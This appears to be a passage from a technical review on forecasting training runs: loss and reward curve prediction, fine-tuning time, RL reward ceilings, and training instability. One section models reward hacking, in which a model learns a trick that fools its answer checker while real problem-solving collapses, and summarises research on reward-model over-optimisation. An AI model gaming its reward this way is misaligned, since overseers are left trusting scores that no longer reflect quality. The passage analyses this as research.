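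| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| NCPL, retrained | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

On loss curves, with pretraining and fine-tuning pooled, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, Claude Opus 5 0.65 and LC-PFN 0.62. These differences are within the statistical uncertainty, so LC-PFN, a small network trained on simulated curves and given no information about the experiment, did about as well as the best language models. The language models' advantage was larger earlier in a run. On a subset of 100 loss curves, with a tenth of each run visible, the two language models' errors were a little under half the error of repeating the value at 20% of the run, and LC-PFN's was 82% of it. With half of each run visible, all three models' errors were 14 or 15% of that same baseline error.

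Even a skill of 0.70 leaves large errors compared with those in the previous section. On the pretraining runs from Marin, an open project that supplied two thirds of that set, Claude Opus 5 was off by 0.15 on average, LC-PFN by 0.25, and repeating the last observed value by 0.53. The multi-power law came within about 0.005 on average, but it was fitted to three completed runs of the same model. A prefix is therefore enough to predict roughly where a loss curve is heading, but an error of 0.15 is far too large to tell two good learning-rate schedules apart.

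Reward curves are harder to predict because the noise can be as large as the trend over the first fifth of a run. Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead of LC-PFN on reward curves. But a model could do well on loss curves and still do badly on reward curves. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning loss curves but scored −0.15 on rewards, because it kept forecasting improvement that didn't come.

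All methods lost most of their skill on the Hugging Face Hub runs, much of it because the logs were sparse. There, each of the ten averages shown to the forecaster typically came from 7 logged points, compared with 59 in the main sets. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the main curves to the same density and added similar noise, even the best smooth curve fitted in hindsight became almost as inaccurate as it was on the Hub runs. The loss was worst for reinforcement learning, where several language models did no better than repeating the last value.

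The researchers also tested forecasts for AI research agents, whose progress curves don't come from a training rule. Such an agent keeps editing a program and saves the best version so far, and its curve has long flat stretches with occasional jumps. Given the first 5 to 20% of a single agent's run, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay at its last observed value. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given several runs on each task together, it could at least rank the tasks by how much improvement remained, with a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the best simpler method.

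### Settings, past runs and tools

If a warmup schedule can make a prefix misleading, knowing the settings should help most when warmup fills much of the prefix. The benchmark results support this. On pretraining runs where warmup covered at least half of the prefix, LC-PFN's error was 44% of the error from using the last observed value as the prediction, compared with 32% on runs whose learning rate was already declining gradually. On the same warmup runs, giving Claude Opus 5 the settings, description and code cut its error by 36%. However, these runs came largely from particular projects, so something else about those projects could be responsible.

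The same information can also make forecasts worse. Across all loss curves, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.71 from the curve alone and 0.65 with the full information. Most of the drop came from 50 fine-tuning runs that passed through their data several times. Once the prompt gave the number of passes, Claude Opus 5 predicted heavy memorisation. This was a reasonable idea about the effect of repeated data, but it badly overestimated the size of that effect, and the typical forecast had the loss falling 2.7 times as far as it did. In one ten-pass run, the loss went from 0.625 at the cutoff to 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full information.

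Examples of similar runs helped much more consistently. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs. For each of 125 questions, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings, excluding any from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few chosen settings). This reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. Three random runs reduced it by only 3%, which is within the noise, and retrieving from a database of 17 runs reduced it by about 10%. Retrieval also made between 11 and 16% of the forecasts more than twice as bad. The benefit doesn't require a language model, since a prior-fitted network related to LC-PFN scored 0.82 when given the same three curves and the main numerical settings, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

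Giving the models tools improved their forecasts little. Both models worked as agents for up to twenty turns, with the files in a folder and Python to analyse them. A second version added literature and code search. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.09 in skill on fine-tuning, or 0.11 with search, but showed no clear gain elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing, and without search it lost 0.06 on fine-tuning. The agents cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. In a pilot, they did what a researcher would do, such as reading the code and fitting power laws, but never revised a forecast after writing it down. An agent that had the curves of related runs did no better than a single answer based on the same curves.

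### Learning from past runs

A forecaster can also be trained on real runs. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) proposes NCPL, which extends scaling laws from model size and data size to the whole configuration of a run. Nobody knows the right formula for so many interacting settings, so NCPL instead uses a language model trained on a large collection of open pretraining runs to predict results such as the final loss. NCPL needs no data from the beginning of the run it predicts, so a team can use it before that run starts.

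*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents NeuNeu, a method for predicting a model's accuracy on a task, which is hard to derive from the loss. NeuNeu extrapolates from the accuracies measured so far and from the losses on individual tokens, since the average loss can hide the few tokens that matter. Across 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44% better on average than logistic scaling laws, which assume that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve.

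The two papers therefore make different predictions from different evidence, and TEA LEAVES gives little basis for choosing between them. Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL to use a prefix as well as the settings. They also trained a version of NeuNeu that predicts the loss from past losses alone, without the token-level information the method was designed to use. That version scored 0.35 on pretraining and 0.15 on fine-tuning. The original NCPL could handle only 16 of the test runs, because the others didn't report all the settings it needs. On those 16, its error was 48% of the last-value baseline's and about twice LC-PFN's, but NCPL was not given any part of the curves.

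Leakage is a serious problem for predictors trained on past runs. The retrained NCPL scored 0.79 on loss curves when its training data included other runs from the same sweep, and 0.28 when it didn't. Part of that drop is chance variation between training runs, but the score of a simple method that copied the most similar past curves also fell, from 0.85 to 0.57. Such interpolation can help a team that repeats nearly the same experiment, but a high score based on it doesn't mean the predictor will work on a new recipe.

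Trained predictors did better with a larger and more varied collection of runs. A language model with 9 billion weights, fine-tuned on 8,727 public runs, reached 0.73 on pretraining and 0.71 on fine-tuning, level with the best commercial models. On reward curves, it did worse than a baseline that repeats the last value.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

All 682 runs were public, so a language model might have seen some of the results in training. To check, Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs that began after 26 September 2026, too late for the tested models to have seen them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74, and LC-PFN scored 0.64. Memory therefore doesn't explain the models' skill on loss curves. But an ensemble of decision trees trained on past runs scored 0.76, so predicting a smooth curve well doesn't take much general knowledge. The check is weaker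 for rewards, because only 19 of the new runs used reinforcement learning.

The Hub results have a different kind of leak. The researchers gave the language models a label for each run's type of learning-rate schedule, which they had worked out from the complete log. If they had used only the first 20% of the log, the label would have been different for 118 of the 232 runs. The models' scores on the Hub runs may therefore be slightly too high.

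A forecaster's intervals should also be calibrated, meaning that an 80% interval contains the true value 80% of the time. On reward curves, GPT-5.6 Sol's intervals did so 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 69%. On a separate set of 350 runs, LC-PFN's intervals contained the true value 53% of the time, so its forecasts were much less certain than they looked. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to stop a run because its predicted chance of success is, say, 5%.

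### Failing runs

Every run in the main comparison reached its end, which is the easy case. Zhao and colleagues separately tested 100 runs that failed, for example because reward collapsed or loss jumped and never came back down, and matched them with 200 healthy runs. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing run above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the visible record ended 2% of the run's planned length before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.73. When it ended 10% before, they scored 0.61 and 0.67. LC-PFN and the retrained NCPL stayed at chance or slightly below.

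A team watching a live run has to decide when to raise an alarm. The researchers allowed each method one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best general method, an ensemble of decision trees that used statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures, and the best language model caught 36%. A simple threshold on the KL divergence, which measures how far reinforcement learning has moved the model from its starting point, caught 51%. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same quantity to label 38 of the 100 runs as failures.

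In this test, the decision trees caught 41% of the failing runs, but 41 of their 82 alarms were false. If only one run in ten failed, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. The loss and reward logs seem to give little advance warning, so better predictions may have to come from gradients, internal activations or the model's outputs.

### Stopping the unpromising runs

Forecasts could save the most money when used for early stopping, which depends on ranking runs correctly, even if the predicted losses are inaccurate. Suppose two runs will end at losses of 3.00 and 3.02. Forecasts of 3.10 and 3.12 are each wrong by 0.10 but put the runs in the right order. Forecasts of 3.02 and 3.00 are each wrong by only 0.02 but reverse the order, so the better run would be stopped.

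Zhao and colleagues tested such decisions by replaying old sweeps. They stopped all n runs of a sweep at 20% of training and continued only the m runs with the best forecasts. If every run uses the same compute, this takes 0.2 + 0.8m/n of the full budget, or 25% for keeping one run out of 16. On ten pretraining sweeps, the final loss of the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first was, on average, above the sweep's best by no more than 1% of the gap between the best and worst final losses. To do as well by continuing the runs that were leading at 20%, a team would have had to keep a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. Compared with that rule, using the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training compute in the first project and 42.6% in the second.

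The evidence for these savings is thin, since they come from ten sweeps analysed after the fact. Across all 33 groups of runs in the replay, with a quarter of each group continued, GPT-5.6 Sol's picks did better than the current leaders once, worse twice and equally well 30 times. No forecaster was significantly better than keeping the leaders on any set of sweeps, and the forecasts brought no improvement on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Skill at predicting curves was also a poor guide to how well a forecaster chose runs. On the Marin pretraining sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill than GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.80 against 0.75, but its top pick fell short of the best run by 19% of the sweep's range. GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities for which run would be best were about right on average, but its top pick was the best run in only 15 of the 33 groups, while the current leader was the best in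 23.

Language models may be more useful when the start of a run doesn't show a change that is coming. The researchers trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze the embeddings, the weights that represent each token, after the 20% cutoff. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both identified the better run in all 36 pairs. But freezing always hurt, so always choosing the unchanged run would have worked equally well. In a second set of 72 runs, some changes unfroze the embeddings and helped. The two language models got 36 and 35 of 36 pairs right with the descriptions, and were at chance without them. These tests covered only one mechanism with large effects, so they don't show how well the language models would handle subtle or unfamiliar changes. In another 18 pairs, the run that was behind at the cutoff always finished ahead. Both language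 models chose the wrong run every time from the curves alone, and the right one every time when they also had the descriptions.

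## When do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stop improving a model?

Fine-tuning usually changes a network's weights only slightly, so the linearised model is reasonable for calculating the training time in advance. Training time can't be calculated this way for reinforcement learning, but a reward such as the share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, so a formula for the reward curve can include a ceiling. Both forecasts cover only the quantity that training optimises, and a model can get worse in other ways before that quantity levels off.

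### Fine-tuning time calculated from the starting weights

Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, calculated how many steps a pretrained image classifier would need to reach a given loss, without training it. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace the network with its linearised model around the pretrained weights w₀, so that the output for an input x is f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀).
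2. Compute the neural tangent kernel Θ from the gradients at w₀.
3. Use Θ to simulate how the outputs on the training examples change over time.
4. Turn these outputs into a loss curve and read off when it reaches the target.

The simulation solves a stochastic differential equation, which has a predictable part and a random part:

df = −ηΘ∇L dt + (η/√b)·G·Σ^(1/2) dn

Here f lists the outputs on all training examples, and ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs. The random part represents batch noise and contains the batch size b, the gradients G of the outputs, the covariance Σ of the gradient noise and a random increment dn. Working with outputs makes the problem much smaller, because 750 images in five classes give 3,750 outputs, while the network has millions of weights.

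With a squared-error loss and no batch noise, the loss is a sum of exponentials, as in a very wide network, and the part along each eigenvector of the kernel shrinks as e^(−2ηλt). Suppose the loss starts at 1 and there are two eigenvectors, with ηλ equal to 0.05 and 0.005. The loss takes 71 steps to fall to 0.05 if 10% of it starts along the slow eigenvector, and 32 steps if 1% does. Pretraining shortens fine-tuning when it gives images of the same class similar gradients, because more of the error then lies along the fast eigenvectors.

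Random projections of the gradients made the kernel twice as fast to compute and a hundred times smaller. The researchers estimated the noise once, at the start, and then scaled it down as the errors shrank. When they kept the noise constant, the simulated error never reached zero, although the real error did.

The tests used ResNets, a common type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Each task had five random classes from another dataset, with up to 150 images per class, and training lasted 150 steps. The method predicted how long the loss would take to come within a chosen percentage of its value at step 150. In 95% of cases, the predicted time was within 13% of the actual time for full gradient descent and within 20% for stochastic gradient descent. Prediction was 30 to 45 times faster than training. But because the target depends on the loss at step 150, the method predicts progress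 within a run of fixed length, and the loss might have kept falling afterwards.

The linearisation becomes less accurate as the weights move further from their starting values. Prediction errors grew with the learning rate and, slightly, with the size of the dataset. When the target was a loss within 1% of the final value, the average error across seven datasets ranged from 5 to 10 steps at low learning rates and from 6 to 21 at a high one. Errors were larger for recognising surface textures, a task quite unlike the object recognition in ImageNet. Even in the best case, the squared-error formula gives a curve that always flattens, so it can't predict a plateau followed by a drop.

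### Does the calculation carry over to language models?

Working with outputs no longer makes the problem smaller for a language model, because the model scores every token in its vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each give 100 billion outputs. Recent studies have mostly examined the more basic question of whether fine-tuning stays close to the linearised model at all.

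*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linearised. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) that this doesn't always hold, and they try to enforce it by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. Their main tests fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On a grammar task, a moderate penalty reduced the gap between the real and the linearised outputs from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. On a film-review classification task, the same penalty reduced the gap from 2.79 to 2.30, but a weak penalty raised it to 3.40. Their theoretical bound on the gap grows with the number of steps, so it gives little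 assurance about the end of a long run.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. This supports using the initial kernel to choose data, but it isn't enough to predict the training time. Doubling every entry of the kernel leaves the cosine similarity at 1 but halves the training time. Cosine similarity is also barely affected by small eigenvalues, which determine when the slowest errors disappear. If a kernel's eigenvalues change from 1 and 0.01 to 1 and 0.02, the cosine similarity is still above 0.9999, but the slow error disappears twice as fast.

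The kernel may still help predict which tasks will end with a high loss. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it from 32 examples per task and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both. For one large dataset this took about 4 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours of fine-tuning. When they trained the same layers on four tasks, the two tasks with the highest ratios also ended with the highest losses. The ratio was much less informative within a task. On IMDb film reviews it varied from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights the team trained, but accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 89.6%.

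*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a rate of convergence for fine-tuning, but only for sufficiently wide networks. Zancato and colleagues compared predicted with actual numbers of steps for image classifiers, but there seems to be no published test of this kind for large language models.

### Fresh examples and repeated ones

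Teams can also forecast the loss from the amount of fine-tuning data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scaling law from earlier research:

L(D) = E + C/D^β

This is the pretraining law without its term for model size. D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the constants depend on the model and the domain. As in pretraining, the predicted loss flattens but never stops falling. However, the law assumes fresh examples, while fine-tuning often passes through a small dataset several times.

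In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), loss on held-out data was lowest after about two passes through 5,000 examples and then rose. Using fresh examples instead of repeated passes lowered the loss, but even with more data, four passes were not the best choice. The score on the trained task held steady as the passes continued, while other abilities declined. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 0.78 before fine-tuning to 0.73 after two passes through a set of support examples and 0.34 after eight. About half the combinations of model and task showed such a decline.

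The loss on held-out data can also rise before the answers get worse. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right 80% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.50. If further training raises that probability to 0.99 without changing any choice, the loss rises to 0.93, because the model is now very confident in its wrong answers. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that in a run of five passes over the training data, the held-out loss was lowest after the first pass, but two scores for overlap with reference answers peaked after the second and third. Both scores then dropped sharply, so the team limited later fine-tuning to two or three passes.

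Fine-tuning can keep improving a model beyond two passes through the data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for examples with long written-out reasoning, many passes through a small set worked better than one pass through a larger set with the same number of updates. The gains levelled off when the model could predict almost every token of its training examples. Teams can use this to recognise when to stop, but not to forecast it.

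### Why reward curves have a different shape

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so each update changes the next batch of training data. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 answers per problem, a group contains both right and wrong answers almost always when the success rate is 50%, but only 15% of the time when it is 1% or 99%.

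A model with one adjustable number shows how this shapes the curve. It gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Gradient ascent on the average reward gives

dp/dt = η·p²(1 − p)²

Going from 1% to 10% takes 95 units of 1/η, going from 10% to 90% takes 27, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 95. The curve is therefore S-shaped, and its slow start looks like a plateau.

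Noise makes the curve harder to read. If success rates differ between problems with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over a random batch of 48 problems varies by about 0.06 even when the model doesn't change. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found rewards harder to extrapolate than losses.

### The sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to look for a formula that predicts these curves. They measured the success rate on 1,000 held-out maths problems every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem, which keeps the sampling error below about 0.004. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the success rate R as a function of compute C:

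R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With the researchers' own recipe, ScaleRL, a model with 8 billion weights had A = 0.610, C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours and B = 1.92. On this curve, the model makes 90% of its gain in about 8,000 GPU-hours and 99% in about 28,000. Late in the run, halving the remaining gap to the ceiling requires about 1.4 times as much total compute, whereas halving the data term in the pretraining law took about 12 times as much data.

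The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rose quickly and didn't follow the sigmoid. For most tests, they fitted the sigmoid to the first half of the run and predicted the second half. In the longest test, they fitted it to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the measured curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.00. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the sigmoid to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. In both cases, the new measurements stayed close to the sigmoid's prediction.

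These tests were easier than the amounts of compute suggest, because the models had made most of their gains before the forecasts began. According to the published constants, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The success rate could therefore rise by at most 0.03 in the second half, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty of a fitted ceiling at 0.02, based on three repeated runs. Predicting that a run has little left to gain helps a team decide when to stop, but these tests don't show that a team could find the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

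### What the ceiling belongs to

If the ceiling depended only on the model, it would not change with the training settings. The next table gives the fitted constants for several ScaleRL runs and the compute needed for 90% of the gain, calculated from those constants.

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | 90% of gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion weights | 0.610 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
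| Batch of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 16,000 |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 0.595 | 2,896 | 8,500 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1,675 | 12,600 |

The larger model has the highest ceiling, but a bigger batch or longer answers also raise the ceiling of the smaller one. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 for the same model and problems. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities, which disturbed the updates. In the finished recipe, the same model reached about the same ceiling without this correction, so a setting's effect on the ceiling depends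 on the other settings.

The ceiling, A, depends on the test problems as well as the model and the training recipe, since adding easy problems to the held-out set would raise A without changing the model. A run that levels off therefore hasn't necessarily reached the model's limit. Early progress doesn't show which recipe has the higher ceiling either, because runs with small batches looked better at first but fell behind later.

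### Runs that kept rising, and runs that fell

A sigmoid always has a ceiling, so a good fit doesn't prove that the run has one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a formula that has none:

R(C) = R₀ + k·ln(C/C_ref)

Here k is the gain per unit of log compute and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the two formulas can fit the same measurements almost equally well. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps, once on maths alone and once on maths and code. Both formulas fitted both runs closely. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The maths run kept rising and stayed closer to the logarithmic formula. The mixed run levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score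 better.

This shows that a close fit to the first 200 steps could not establish whether improvement was about to slow down. It doesn't show that adding code causes saturation, because there was only one run of each kind. Forecasts were most reliable for maths and for averages over several tests, and less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 report from Meta that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose logarithmically with the number of reinforcement-learning steps. A bounded score can't keep rising logarithmically forever, but a run may end long before the score reaches its bound.

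Other runs improve and then get worse. Khatri and colleagues found that a recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In such runs, answers often grew so long that the system had to cut them off. When it cut off 10 to 15% of them, performance typically declined and didn't recover without intervention. The fitted sigmoid only rises with compute, so it can't forecast such a decline. Zhao and colleagues found no reliable early warning in the reward logs of failing runs.

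### When the reward settles but quality falls

A reward is usually a proxy for quality, such as an automatic check of the final answer or another model's estimate of what people would prefer. Even after the reward seems to have settled, training can lead the model to produce outputs that score well without being good.

Suppose a model can solve problems honestly, which earns the reward 90% of the time, or use a trick that fools the checker 95% of the time without solving anything. The model has already learned the honest method and uses the trick on 1% of problems. The advantage of the trick is only 0.05, so its share s follows the earlier equation at a twentieth of the speed:

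ds/dt = 0.05·η·s²(1 − s)²

The share takes about 1,900 units of time to reach 10%, during which the average reward rises only from 0.9005 to 0.905. Over the next 530 units, the share rises from 10% to 90%, the average reward rises to 0.945, and the fraction of problems the model really solves falls from 81% to 9%. With batch noise of 0.06, the reward curve would look almost flat throughout.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the standard of true quality, trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, and then trained a language model to score well on the proxies. As training went on, the true score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the true score followed d(α − β ln d), where d is the square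 root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Fitting α and β requires measurements of true quality, so the proxy score alone is not enough to locate the peak.

Even an accurate reward can hide a loss of ability if it covers only part of what matters. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on separate tests stopped improving while the success rate on problems held out from the training set kept rising. Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in maths, that training raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. The average success rate in one attempt rises from 25.5% to 50%, but with 1,024 attempts it falls from almost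 100% to 50%.

Training can also raise a model's success rate over many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved at first, training on maths raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also compared 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

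## Can divergence and loss spikes be foreseen?

A forecast of a run's final loss is useless if the run breaks down first. Divergence is when the loss climbs without limit. A loss spike is a jump within a few steps, after which the loss returns to its earlier path. In slow degradation, the loss stops improving, creeps upwards and never recovers. Engineers often don't find out whether a jump was a spike or the start of a divergence, because they restart from an earlier checkpoint instead of waiting. In their tests, Zhao and colleagues found little advance warning of failure in loss and reward logs, so better forecasts probably have to be based on the causes of failure.

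### Why training becomes unstable

The simplest cause of divergence and loss spikes is a learning rate above 2 divided by the curvature. The network with two weights, a and b, and output ab recovered from this by moving to a flatter region, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this network as the smallest model of a loss spike. Starting from a = 5 and b = 0.19, the network recovers at a learning rate of 0.1 but diverges at 0.2, with the loss passing 3,000 on the sixth step. It is not yet known whether spikes in large pretraining runs work this way.

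Attention layers can also destabilize the training of language models. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score called an attention logit. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 10 and 9.9 give weights of about 52% and 48%, but if both scores grow a hundredfold, to 1,000 and 990, the first token gets more than 99.99% of the weight. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest logit can grow steadily, often almost linearly, until attention is too concentrated and the gradients spike.

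Such steady growth is easy to extrapolate, but nobody has a reliable figure for how large the logits can get before they become dangerous. Kimi K2's developers used QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights of any attention head (one of a layer's parallel attention units) whose largest logit exceeds 100. Yet *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports maximum logits of about 4,800 in a finished 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and fine-tuning barely changed that maximum. Clipping can also do damage: in preliminary experiments for *Motif 3* (2026), where several heads shared one set of key weights, it shrank those weights faster than training could restore them, and they eventually degenerated towards zero.

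The optimiser can cause spikes too. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its past squared gradients. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, each step moves the average only 0.1% of the way towards the latest squared gradient, so the average can be far out of date. If a gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger, the average rises by about 10%, and the step is 9.5 times its usual size (ignoring Adam's separate averaging of the gradient itself). With β₂ = 0.95, the step is only about 4 times as large as usual.

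*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this kind of lag in a transformer with 10 million weights. Before each of seven spikes, the average had been shrinking by 0.1% per step in parts of the network, the rate expected when new gradients are negligible. A shrinking average makes the steps larger, until they are too large for the curvature. Sustained periods above the limit matched all seven spikes, but batch noise made their exact timing hard to predict. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

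Slow degradation can come from rounding. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies the output logits, the scores a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. Adam tends to make all of them drift in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But most training uses a 16-bit number format with only about two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are less than 0.01 apart, but near 1,000 they are 4 apart, so clearly different scores can round to the same number.

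The researchers trained models with 28 million weights at a high learning rate on about 570 tokens per weight. Runs with the least precise output layer failed first, and runs with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later. Runs that used 32-bit numbers in the output layer stayed stable with all five random seeds, even though their logits also grew. Logit size alone is therefore a poor warning sign. Rounding error is a better one because it grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, and a team can measure it by recalculating the logits at higher precision. The researchers didn't test how often this method would give false alarms.

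### A fractal border between success and failure

Even a team that knows the causes may not be able to say exactly which settings will fail. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a tiny network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 neurons and 272 weights. He gave its two layers separate learning rates and trained it for 500 or 1,000 steps at each pair of rates on a fine grid, always with the same data and starting weights. He coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged, and zoomed in on the border between the two about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

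The border never became smooth, and it showed new detail across more than ten orders of magnitude, down to the limit of the computer's precision. This held in all six conditions he tried: two kinds of nonlinear neuron, a linear network, random batches of 16 examples, a single training example, and a grid that varied the average starting weight instead of one of the learning rates. He was surprised that batch noise didn't blur the pattern.

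Fractal dimension measures how crinkled such a border is. One can estimate it by laying a grid of squares over the picture, counting the squares the border passes through, and counting again with squares a tenth as wide. If the count grows by a factor of 10^D, the dimension is D. The count grows about 10 times for a smooth curve (D = 1) and 100 times for a solid area (D = 2). Sohl-Dickstein's borders had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98.

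The border's dimension, D, also determines how much extra precision helps. Suppose a team knows its learning rates only to within one square of the picture, so it can't predict the outcome in any square on the border. With squares a tenth as wide, the unpredictable share of the picture falls by a factor of 10^(2−D). The share falls tenfold for a smooth border (D = 1) and 2.8-fold for D = 1.55, but by less than 5% for D = 1.98.

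Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment with a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had 95,973 weights and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare, with one learning rate for its attention layers and another for the rest. The stable region had an irregular border, with a fractal dimension that ranged from 1.54 to 1.98 depending on the location.

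That result is weaker evidence about divergence than it looks. Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its recent loss was low enough, had fallen far enough and was steady enough, so a run could fail the test without diverging. One model that failed completed "To be or not to be" with a string of mostly real English words. If many runs end near a cutoff, tiny differences will scatter them on both sides of it, and a region of randomly scattered points has a dimension of 2.

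### How wide is the unpredictable zone?

A fractal border doesn't need a complicated network. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a ripple to a parabola with one weight:

f(x) = x² + ε cos(2πx/λ)

Here ε is the height of the ripple and λ is its wavelength. A slightly different learning rate moves x to a slightly different place, but on a rough surface the gradient there can be quite different, so the two runs soon separate. In Liu's experiments, the border became fractal roughly when the ripple became strong enough to make the curve bend downwards in places, which happens when ε/λ² exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. The losses of real networks also bend downwards in places, so Liu proposes this as an explanation for their fractal borders.

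The example also shows that a very crinkled border can be confined to part of the range. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, Liu tested learning rates η from 0 to 1.5 and found a dimension of 0.996, almost the maximum of 1 for points on a line. One step of gradient descent gives

x → (1 − 2η)x + 12.6η sin(2πx/λ)

If η is between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks x and the second is never larger than 12.6η, so the run can't diverge. The fractal border therefore lies entirely above 1, in the top third of the range. Below 1, a team could be sure that the loss would stay bounded, but not that the weights would settle. The curvature at the bottom of the ripple is about 790, so settling there would require a learning rate below roughly 0.0025.

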